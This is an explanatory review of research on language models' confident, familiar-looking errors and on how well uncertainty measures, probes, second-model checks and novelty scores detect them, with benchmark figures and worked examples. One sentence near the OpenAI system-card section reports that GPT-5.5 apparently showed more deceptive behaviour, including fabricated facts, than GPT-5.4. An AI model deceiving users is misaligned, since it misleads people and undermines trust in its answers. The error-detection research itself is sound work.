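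The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that the rest of the prompt doesn't change how plausible the two keys are relative to each other, although careful reading of the question would change that. Hu and colleagues expect this assumption to hold when the two keys rarely appeared together in training. If a model has often seen them together, it may have learned which one matters. They also describe a weaker version, in which the prompt has some influence but a large enough difference in frequency outweighs it.

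Hu and colleagues built 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes one scientist in terms that fit both, then adds a fact that rules out the other. Given only the two names and no web search, the models had error rates from 2.5 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 37.2 percent (DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning). When the prompt also included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the other two had error rates of at most 3.4 percent.

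Missing knowledge explains only some of the errors. Hu and colleagues also asked the models separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. Depending on the configuration, between 36 and 80 percent of the errors were on questions where the model had answered both correctly. The questions were designed to mislead, so the error rates don't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary use. Gemini also helped write the questions, so the results don't show whether it is really better than the other models.

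### Famous names

Hu and colleagues also tested whether models simply prefer famous scientists, and found that they don't. They measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. GPT-5.2 with high thinking chose the wrong scientist on 8.2 percent of the questions where that scientist was the more famous, and on 13.5 percent of the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is an association between a person and a particular award, institution or field.

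This might seem to make familiar answers safer. But reviewers see which scientist the model named, and they don't know which one is correct. The published figures allow the answers to be sorted that way. The wrong scientist was the more famous in 61.3 percent of the questions, or 1,793 of them. GPT-5.2 made 147 errors on these, all of which named the more famous scientist. On the other 1,132 questions, it named the more famous scientist correctly 979 times. So 147 of its 1,126 answers that named the more famous scientist were wrong, or 13.1 percent. The same calculation works for other models:

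| Configuration | Errors among answers naming the more famous scientist | Errors among answers naming the less famous scientist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 13.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 29.5% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 48.3% | 28.5% |

For all three models, checking the obscure names first would have found fewer errors than checking the famous ones first, because the less famous scientist was usually the correct answer in this set. If the famous and the less famous scientist had each been correct in half the questions, GPT-5.2's error rates imply that 8.7 percent of its famous answers and 12.8 percent of its obscure ones would have been wrong. Whether unfamiliar answers are more likely to be wrong therefore depends partly on how often the correct answer is unfamiliar.

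### Does frequency cause the shortcut?

In September 2026, a group including three of the same researchers tested parts of this account in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They found that blanking out one keyword in a question about scientists could strongly change which candidate a model preferred. But the effect was about as large when the original answer was correct (0.50 on their scale) as when it was wrong (0.45). So relying heavily on one familiar cue is not in itself a sign of error.

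They also tested frequency directly. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared some facts, and continued training three open models on text that repeated one of the shared facts more often for one person than for the other. They then measured how far that fact shifted a model's preference towards the person it had appeared with more often:

| Model | Shift with equal exposure | Shift with the most unequal exposure |
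|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.564 |

Since the researchers controlled the exposure, this is evidence that frequency causes the preference. But the effect was small for Llama-3.2, and a shift in preference doesn't always change the answer. Outside researchers can't check whether frequency also caused the errors of commercial models such as GPT-5.2, because their training text is private.

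Models also ignore conditions that are plainly stated in the question. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions, each with two options, one tempting but wrong. In one question, a toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund, while the payroll office only scans receipts. The user asks what to give payroll. The right answer is a copy, but one model chose the original. Gemini got 3.6 percent of the 500 questions wrong, GPT 8.8 percent, Claude 16.2 percent and DeepSeek 36.4 percent. "Submit the original receipt" is sensible advice in most situations, so a novelty score based only on the answer provides no grounds for flagging it.

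### Old answers to new questions

Shortcuts are easiest to recognise when a question closely resembles a famous one. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected simple puzzles in Chinese and changed a few words in each so that it had a different solution. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Their test, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text puzzles and 57 pairs of image puzzles.

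Yan and colleagues also tried telling the models that the puzzles contained no mistakes and that they should follow the wording literally. These are the scores on the text puzzles, out of 100:

| Model | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles | Altered puzzles with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
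| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 80.0 | 25.1 | 29.2 |

The average drop across all the models was 52 points. The instruction helped only a little, which suggests that most of the drop did not come from models taking the changes for typing errors and answering the puzzle they thought the user meant. Models did especially badly on altered puzzles that have no solution. OpenAI o1 recognised 13.8 percent of these as unsolvable and DeepSeek-R1 only 3.1 percent.

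The gap probably overstates how much models recite. Yan and colleagues chose originals that models could already solve, which raises the figures in the first column. Their scores also count every wrong answer, whether or not it matches the original puzzle's answer. The models date from early 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current ones make such mistakes.

In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give a problem's original answer after the problem has been changed. They swapped each problem's answer with one of its given numbers. For example, "A tray holds 4 rows of 6 eggs. How many eggs are there?" would become "A tray holds 24 eggs in 4 rows. How many are in each row?" The correct answer changes from 24 to 6, so a model that answers 24 may be repeating the original answer. They tested 20 open models on problems from six mathematics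 tests.

Between 0.2 and 2.9 percent of the models' answers to the rewritten problems matched the original answers. The rate was 1.4 percent for problems from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. The models got about 23 percent of those problems wrong on average, so matches made up roughly 6 percent of the errors. Matches were generally more common for older tests, which models are more likely to have seen in training. But Zhao and colleagues call their evidence of memorisation suggestive, because they had no access to most models' training text. Some matches may also be coincidences or arithmetic slips.

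This is much rarer than the RoR-Bench results might suggest, but two differences between the tests could explain why. Zhao and colleagues' rewritten problems state the old answer as a given, which makes it an unlikely answer to the new question. Most school arithmetic problems are also much less famous than the puzzles in RoR-Bench. Recitation may therefore be a serious problem mainly for questions that resemble very well-known ones.

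### A reversed Monty Hall problem

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without a reasoning mode. Average accuracy was 96 percent on 50 textbook probability exercises but 59 percent on 20 counterintuitive problems. The best configuration, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84 percent on the counterintuitive problems.

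One of these was based on the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat. The contestant should switch to the remaining door, which has the car two times out of three.

In the altered version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestants want a particular "golden" sheep that a billionaire will pay to get back. The host cannot tell the two sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two, and it turns out to be the ordinary sheep. The contestant's first choice could have been any of the three:

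| First choice | Probability | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

If the contestant chose the golden sheep, the host has to show the ordinary one. If the contestant chose the car, the host shows either sheep with equal probability. So the host shows the ordinary sheep with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and in two-thirds of those cases the contestant already has the golden sheep. A contestant who wants the golden sheep should therefore not switch. Avena and colleagues report that several models gave the classic answer, "switch", but don't say how many.

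A question about a billionaire's lost sheep is very unusual, but "switch" is the standard answer to three-door puzzles. If the reference set consists of such answers, a novelty score would rate the wrong answer, "switch", as familiar and the correct one, "not switch", as unusual. Scoring the question instead would flag this puzzle for review, but both answers would get the same score, so it couldn't help a reviewer choose between them. Scoring the question and answer together might help only if the reference set contained this altered version or something very like it.

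### Mistakes that people make too

A model can also give a familiar wrong answer because the text it learned from is wrong. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors assumes error-free training text, but people write down many things that aren't true. As *When the Wrong Key Wins* notes, Lin, Hilton and Evans used a test called TruthfulQA in 2022 to show that models can reproduce common human falsehoods.

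Suppose 60 percent of the passages that name Australia's capital give Sydney and 40 percent give Canberra. A model that matches this text exactly will answer "Sydney" 60 percent of the time. If it always picks the most probable answer, as some services set it to do, it will answer "Sydney" every time. Learning the text more accurately would not help, because the error is in the text. Real proportions are usually harder to measure. Later training on human ratings or verified answers can correct some of these mistakes.

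Misconceptions also differ from the car wash and Monty Hall errors in that a reviewer has to know or look up the relevant fact to catch one. A careful reader can see from the question alone that the car has to be at the car wash, but can't work out Australia's capital that way.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* sorts errors into four kinds: the model lacks the knowledge, has learned something wrong, is distracted by the context, or wavers between several answers. Wrong knowledge accounted for 47.6 percent of errors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 5.4 percent on the questions about scientists. These figures are approximate because the rules for sorting errors differed between tests. Wrong knowledge can include false associations that no person believes, as well as popular misconceptions.

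The researchers expect uncertainty measures to detect such errors poorly and recommend comparing the answers with outside evidence. Novelty scores also miss popular misconceptions, such as the Sydney answer. Using an archive of corrected answers as the reference set would help only if the archive covered the same question, in which case a reviewer could look up the answer.

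## How common are confident errors on ordinary questions?

The car wash question and the reversed Monty Hall problem were written to mislead models, so they don't show how often ordinary users get wrong answers. OpenAI has published several measurements of this from its own users' conversations, but it did not report how confident the models were in their errors. The evidence on confidence comes from separate experiments, mostly with trivia questions and small open models.

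### Errors in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on the model's safety tests, reports factual error rates for answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access picked out the factual claims in each answer and looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI then calculated the share of claims with any error and the share of answers with at least one major error.

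The card compares two GPT-5 models with the ones they replaced. The faster model, gpt-5-main, replaced GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, replaced o3. The figures below come from a chart in the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The models could search the web.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
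|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Responses from gpt-5-thinking typically made about 7.5 claims and averaged about one wrong claim for every three responses. If every error had been major, all of them would have been in the 4.8 percent of responses with a major error, and those responses would have averaged about seven wrong claims each, nearly every claim they made. So most of the errors were probably minor. Even so, a service that gives 100,000 answers a day at this rate would send out 4,800 with a major error, five times as many as ten experts could check.

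The grading model is the weakest part of this measurement. Independent human judges agreed with it on 75 percent of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. But disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large next to an error rate of 4.5 percent, so the true rates could be quite different. The comparison between models is more reliable, because the same grader checked them all. The grader may also miss errors that many web pages repeat, because it relies on the web.

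OpenAI did not give the number of conversations, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the conversations are private. The figures cover only one company's users in 2025.

### Benchmarks give very different rates

The same GPT-5 models did much worse on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Wang and colleagues used. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55 percent of the questions correctly and 40 percent wrongly, and presumably declined to answer the rest. Its SimpleQA error rate was about eight times the share of its ChatGPT responses with a major error.

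With browsing enabled, gpt-5-thinking got at most 1 percent of its claims wrong on two other public tests, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, compared with 4.5 percent in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. LongFact consists of prompts for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts, and FActScore consists of prompts for biographies of notable people. On both tests, o3 graded the answers by listing their claims and then checking them on the web in groups of ten.

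Some of these differences come from web access and the way OpenAI counted errors, and the rest come from the questions. Researchers often choose benchmark questions because they are hard for models or because a program can easily grade the answers. ChatGPT users also ask for advice, code and help with their own documents. A benchmark error rate may be useful for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate how often users get wrong answers.

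Error rates on SimpleQA also depend heavily on how often a model declines to answer. The small models gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini answered similar shares of the questions correctly, 22 and 24 percent. But o4-mini answered 75 percent wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 26 percent wrongly because it declined about half the questions.

### Newer models and flagged conversations

OpenAI repeated the measurement on representative conversations with the thinking version of GPT-5.2 and found it on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, reported a clearer improvement, with 30 percent fewer responses containing errors than for GPT-5.1. That figure is for the highest reasoning setting and seems to count any error, which may explain the difference. The error rate itself is also unknown, since a 30 percent reduction could be a drop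 from 20 percent to 14 or from 5 to 3.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports errors on a different set of conversations, those in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI says this set is meant to capture cases especially prone to error and does not represent all traffic. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23 percent more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

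If errors are independent, a response with 10 claims, each with a 5 percent chance of being wrong, has a 40 percent chance of containing an error. If the chance of error per claim falls by 23 percent, to 3.85 percent, but the response grows to 13 claims, it still has a 40 percent chance of containing one. Reviewers who check whole responses may therefore find just as many responses with errors, even though each claim is more likely to be correct.

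OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses flagged conversations. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the mistake the user had reported. It expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

The blogger thezvi pointed out in *GPT 5.5* that testing on old failures should give any new model a small advantage. A bias that matters more for novelty-first review is that users can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia won't report that answer as an error, so familiar-looking mistakes probably make up a smaller share of flagged errors than of all errors.

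OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for deceptive behaviour, including fabricated facts, on representative conversations. The results suggested an increase over GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations created false positives and may have affected the two models differently.

### Not knowing, and erring despite knowing

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the fact or in spite of having it, and it may be certain or uncertain in either case. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, used these two distinctions to sort errors into four kinds:

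| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the right answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Lacks the right answer** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The researchers tested three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set drawn from search-engine queries. For each question, they collected a model's most probable answer and five randomly sampled ones. They counted a fact as known to the model if all six answers were correct and as unknown if none was. On TriviaQA, about 66 percent of the facts were known and about 30 percent were unknown. On Natural Questions, about a third were known. Fewer than 6 percent of the questions got a mix of correct and incorrect answers, and the researchers excluded these.

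They then asked the known questions again with different prompts, some of which imitated ordinary users or told the model to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate answers. The new prompts also contained one sample question and answer instead of three, so the instruction may not have caused the change. The models got 3.7 to 6.4 percent of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7.1 to 13.9 percent of the known Natural Questions, depending on the model and the prompt.

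To check that the models had the missing answers, Simhi and colleagues tried steering them. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal representations of right and wrong answers, then added a multiple of it while the model was answering. Steering gives the model no new facts, so it should mainly help with answers the model already has. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions and 5 to 7 percent of the errors on unknown ones. The corrections on unknown questions suggest that the models had stored some of the "unknown" facts. This is consistent with Calderon and colleagues' work on stored facts that models fail to recall.

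### How many of those errors are confident?

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over several sampled answers once they are grouped by meaning. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, if they split evenly between two meanings.

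They counted an answer as certain if its certainty score was above a threshold. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they chose the threshold that gave the fewest mistakes when classing certain answers as right and uncertain ones as wrong. Between 9 and 43 percent of the errors on known questions still scored above the threshold, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty.

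This percentage is easy to misread, since it is a share of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer. The published figures for Mistral-7B allow a rough estimate of the share of all questions:

| Out of 100 questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | 64.6 | 31.1 |
| Model lacks the answer | 31.8 | 64.2 |
| Wrong despite knowing | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Wrong despite knowing, and certain | 0.6 | 1.1 |

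The last two rows are approximate because the researchers used somewhat different sets of prompts for the two steps. Both rows use only the first measure of certainty, the first token's probability. By this estimate, a confident error on a known fact occurs in about one in 180 questions in TriviaQA and one in 90 in Natural Questions. But the much larger group of questions that the model can't answer must also produce some confident errors. Simhi and colleagues left those out because they wanted cases that missing knowledge could not explain, so their 9 to 43 percent doesn't measure the share of all errors that a model makes confidently.

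The threshold for calling an answer "certain" can also be low. In an earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), the best threshold for one test of Mistral-7B was a first-token probability of only 0.5, and about 20 percent of the errors were above it. In the version of Mistral-7B further trained to follow instructions, about 20 percent of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. This training seems to make wrong answers look more certain, which matters because most people use models that have had it.

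The earlier study found that 10 to 40 percent of errors on known questions were above the threshold. It has the same first author and nearly the same method, so it adds little independent support. An exact-match program may count a correct answer in different words as an error, so the researchers took the useful precaution of removing apparent errors that might have been correct, which were between 10 and 45 percent of the total.

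Some of these confident errors might occur only because of a particular prompt, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same errors recurred when they changed the prompt. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, an average of 40.6 percent of the confident errors that occurred under either of two prompts occurred under both, compared with 13.6 percent for random groups of errors of the same size. The errors therefore depend at least partly on the question. Certainty was about as high in the errors of Gemma-2-27B as in those of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, but both models are small by current standards.

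### Errors that a model repeats

Another way to measure a model's certainty, without using its probabilities, is to ask it the same question many times. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each model's most probable answer to a question, then sampled 15 more. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing. A separate program treated two answers as equivalent if each implied the other.

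Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes 15 repeats a less strict test than at a temperature of 1. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-word answer with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it gives the wrong answer 15 times in a row with probability 0.8^15, or about 3.5 percent. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities to 0.64 and 0.04 and rescales them. The model then gives the wrong answer 94 percent of the time, and the chance of 15 repeats rises to about 40 percent. Some self-consistent errors are therefore ones where the model also gives other answers a noticeable probability.

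Tan and colleagues counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one sample to the next, but the number of self-consistent errors, which the model repeats, stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be repeated ones. Suppose a small model makes 30 varying errors and 10 repeated ones, and a larger model makes 10 of each. The share of errors that are repeated rises from a quarter to a half.

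The trend may not continue in the largest commercial models, which Tan and colleagues didn't test. A rate measured on trivia and science questions also isn't an estimate for a chatbot, whose users ask many questions that have no single short answer to repeat.

### How well do detectors find them?

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of error detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The first used the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The second asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True". The third was semantic entropy. The fourth was a probe, a small neural network trained to recognise errors from the model's internal representations of answers that researchers had already marked right or wrong. The researchers tested the probe on the question set it was trained on and on the other set.

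They compared two sets of answers for each model, one in which all the errors were self-consistent and one in which all of them varied. The two sets contained equal numbers of errors. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the four models and the two question sets:

| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model | 0.79 | 0.66 |
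| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy was the best detector that needed no training when the model's errors varied, but it was slightly worse than guessing when the model repeated the same wrong answer. When the model gives the same answer every time, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, whether the answer is right or wrong. If 80 percent of the right answers also have an entropy of 0, a self-consistent error ties with those and scores lower than the rest. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

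The other results are more informative because they don't follow from the definition. Token probabilities detected self-consistent errors only slightly better than guessing, so these errors have about the same probabilities as correct answers. The probes did better, so a model's internal representations contain some information about these errors that isn't apparent from its answers. But the probes did worse than on varying errors, and worse again on a set of questions they hadn't been trained on. Simhi and colleagues also found that probes did better on confident errors than certainty measures or special prompts did, though they tested only errors on questions the model knew the answer to.

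None of these experiments measured whether the wrong answers were familiar, and an error that a model repeats can still be novel. For example, a model might name the same nonexistent book every time, and a novelty score based on a library catalogue would still rate the book as novel.

### Using a second model

Different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6 percent led Llama3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's internal representations of it. The second model doesn't have to answer the question itself. The final score combines the two probes:

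$$\text{score} = (1 - \lambda)\, s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}$$

Here $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{second}}$ are the scores from the probes on the two models, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researchers chose using separate data. Combining the scores raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 on the same question set and from 0.75 to 0.83 on the other.

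The benefit depends on the second model. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the probe on Qwen2.5-7B alone had an AUROC of 0.825. These are the results with four different second models:

| Second model | Weight on second model (λ) | Second probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
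| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With the two large models, the result relied almost entirely on the second probe. For Qwen2.5-72B the best weight was 1, so the first model's representations added nothing. Much of the improvement may come from using a second model with more knowledge, which would be hard to do when checking the largest models. But Llama3.2-3B also helped, although it is smaller than the model it was checking. That improvement must have come from making different mistakes or representing the answers differently.

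The evidence for low overlap between models comes from a single pair, and the finding probably doesn't hold for every kind of error. For example, two models trained on the same web pages are likely to share a popular misconception.

The method may still be practical for people who review a commercial model's answers. They usually can't train a probe on that model, because its developer keeps the internal representations private. But they can run an open model on the questions and answers and train a probe on that model's representations, if they have enough answers already marked by experts.

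## How well do novelty scores find wrong language-model outputs?

Tan and colleagues' detectors relied on a model's confidence or learned from answers that researchers had marked right or wrong. A novelty score can work with only a reference set. Researchers have tested two kinds of novelty score on outputs they knew to be right or wrong. Counts of how often an output's word sequences occur in the model's training text were weak signals of error, and distances computed by density-based estimators were often worse than guessing. The distances became useful once researchers compared outputs only with correct answers and trained a program on labelled errors.

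### Counting word sequences

The developers of RedPajama, a public text collection, also published models trained on it. For *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, researchers at the Université de Montréal indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of the collection so they could compare each answer with its model's training data. Their index, a suffix array, lists every position in the text, sorted by the tokens that follow it. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, like words with the same beginning in a dictionary, so a program can count them without reading the whole text.

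The simplest score is the average count

$$S(z) = \frac{1}{|G(z)|} \sum_{g \in G(z)} \text{Count}(g)$$

where $z$ is a question or an answer, $G(z)$ is the set of all runs of $n$ tokens in it, and $\text{Count}(g)$ is how often the run $g$ occurs in the training text. The researchers used runs of one to five tokens. A low average means that the text is unfamiliar.

One of their example questions asks which two authors were responsible for the *Communist Manifesto*, published on "Feb 21, 1848". These are the counts for five of its three-token runs:

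| Run of three tokens | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| "21, 1848" | 4,649 |
| "Published on Feb" | 12,812 |
| "on Feb 21" | 28,923 |
| "for the Communist" | 56,306 |
| "Manifesto" | 1,616,091 |

The average is about 344,000, but "Manifesto" (which the model splits into three tokens) accounts for 94 percent of the total. Replacing the date with one that occurred only ten times would hardly change the average. The researchers therefore also tried a score that divides each run's count by the count of the same run without its last token, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. This score estimates how predictable each token is from the few before it, and a single very common run affects it less.

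Another weakness of counting exact runs is that ordinary text contains many new ones. In one set of search-engine questions, 21 percent of the four-token runs and 44 percent of the five-token runs never occur in the 1.3 trillion tokens. The run "asked king to send him", from another set, is also missing. Much of the novelty this method finds is therefore only a new arrangement of common words.

### What the counts predicted

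The researchers had RedPajama models with 3 and 7 billion parameters answer three sets of questions. TriviaQA and an open version of Natural Questions require the model to answer from memory. In CoQA, the answer is usually a few words from a passage the model receives. In the main analysis, an answer counted as wrong unless it exactly matched a reference answer. A looser rule accepted answers that shared enough words with a reference answer.

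Counts for the question had an AUROC of about 0.6 on the two open sets and no measurable relationship with correctness on CoQA. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.6 means the two averages are about a third of a standard deviation apart. On TriviaQA, the difference between the averages was statistically significant, but the scores still overlapped heavily. The answer's average log-probability predicted correctness better on all three sets.

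Counts for the answer did not rise or fall steadily with correctness. Very frequent answers were often wrong, which the researchers attribute to memorised or templated text. Among less frequent answers, which tended to be genuine names, a higher count went with being right. A single ranking from rare to common can't represent such a pattern. Suppose a model gives 300 answers:

| How common the answer is | Answers | Wrong |
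|---|---|---|
| Rare | 100 | 60 |
| Fairly common | 100 | 30 |
| Very common | 100 | 60 |

In this invented example, novelty has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even though the counts contain useful information. Someone who checked the answers from rarest to most common would do well at first, but would reach the very common wrong answers last.

On CoQA, how often the whole answer appeared in the training text was strongly associated with correctness under the exact-match rule, but less so under the looser one. The exact-match rule may have caused part of the association, because an unnecessary word makes an answer fail to match the reference and also makes it rarer in the training text.

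### Adding counts to confidence

Because a weak signal can still be useful alongside a better one, the researchers trained decision trees to tell right answers from wrong ones. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the log-probability is above a certain value. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be correct half the time. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model and trees with up to three tests in a row:

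| Question set | Answer's log-probability only | With counts and the question's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Natural Questions | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are about as small as the variation between repeated runs. The gain of 14 points on Natural Questions is less impressive than it looks. The tree without counts is a poor baseline, since a single cut-off on log-probability was already correct 64.2 percent of the time. Some of the improvement also came from finding malformed outputs, which doesn't require an expert or an index of 1.3 trillion tokens. For example, when asked when the Tower of London was finished, the model answered "Q:", copying the format of the sample questions in its prompt. All such outputs have the same count-based score, and in one tree a narrow range of scores isolated 57 wrong outputs.

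Under the looser marking rule, adding counts raised accuracy on Natural Questions by 11 points for the 7-billion-parameter model but lowered it by 5 points for the 3-billion-parameter one.

### Measuring distance

Density-based estimators compare internal representations, so a new arrangement of common words need not look novel. The best-known one uses the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 for detecting images unlike those a classifier had learned from. A program averages the representations of all the tokens in an answer to get one list of numbers, $e$. It does the same for each answer in the reference set and calculates their mean, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance is

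$$\text{MD}(e) = \sqrt{(e - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e - \mu)}$$

$\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to differences in directions where the reference answers hardly vary. If the numbers vary independently, the formula is equivalent to dividing each number's difference from its mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

The relative version subtracts the distance from a background set, such as general web text:

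$$\text{RMD}(e) = \text{MD}(e) - \text{MD}_0(e)$$

This is meant to pick out answers that are unusual for the task but not unusual in general. Real representations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the two numbers vary independently and have a mean of 0 in both sets. Their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5 in the reference set and both 2 in the background set.

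| Answer | Representation | Distance from reference set | Distance from background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 2) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (8, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A and B are both an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean, but B has four times the Mahalanobis distance because reference answers rarely differ in that direction. C is unusual compared with both sets, so its relative distance is the same as that of A, a typical answer. Relative distance can therefore miss outputs like C, including some kinds of nonsense.

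### Distance against 45 other scores

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores, including both distances, on four tasks with each of three models: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B.

In the RAGTruth task, models summarise documents or answer questions from them, and human annotators marked any statement that the documents don't support, even if it is true. The other three tasks come from HalluLens, a test based on Wikipedia. It contains short factual questions, requests for long answers, and questions about things that don't exist, where the right response is to say so. A larger model judged these answers, and a second judge led to similar rankings of the scores. For each task, the researchers used 1,000 examples as the reference set and about 2,000 to test the scores. These are the AUROCs, averaged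 over the three models:

| Score | Answers from documents | Short questions | Long answers | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Average log-probability | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Total log-probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Length of the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

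The log-probability scores have their signs reversed so that less confident answers score higher. Neither distance score averaged above 0.5 on any task, and each was among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations. A third distance score, designed to be less sensitive to outliers in the reference set, was among the five worst in 7 combinations.

None of the other scores was reliable everywhere. On answers from documents, checking the longest answers first would have worked as well on average as any of the 46 scores. Looking for answers that are too generic didn't help either. Pointwise mutual information compares an answer's probability with and without the question, and flags answers that would have been nearly as probable without it. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.33 to 0.51.

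### Why distance did worse than guessing

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer need not be unusual, because it comes from the same model as the right ones. This is plausible and fits the experiments on spurious associations, where models were as confident in wrong guesses as in right ones. It would also explain an AUROC near 0.5, as on the short questions, since distance measures how typical an answer is. But an AUROC of 0.27 means that wrong answers tended to be closer to the reference set than right ones, which needs a further explanation.

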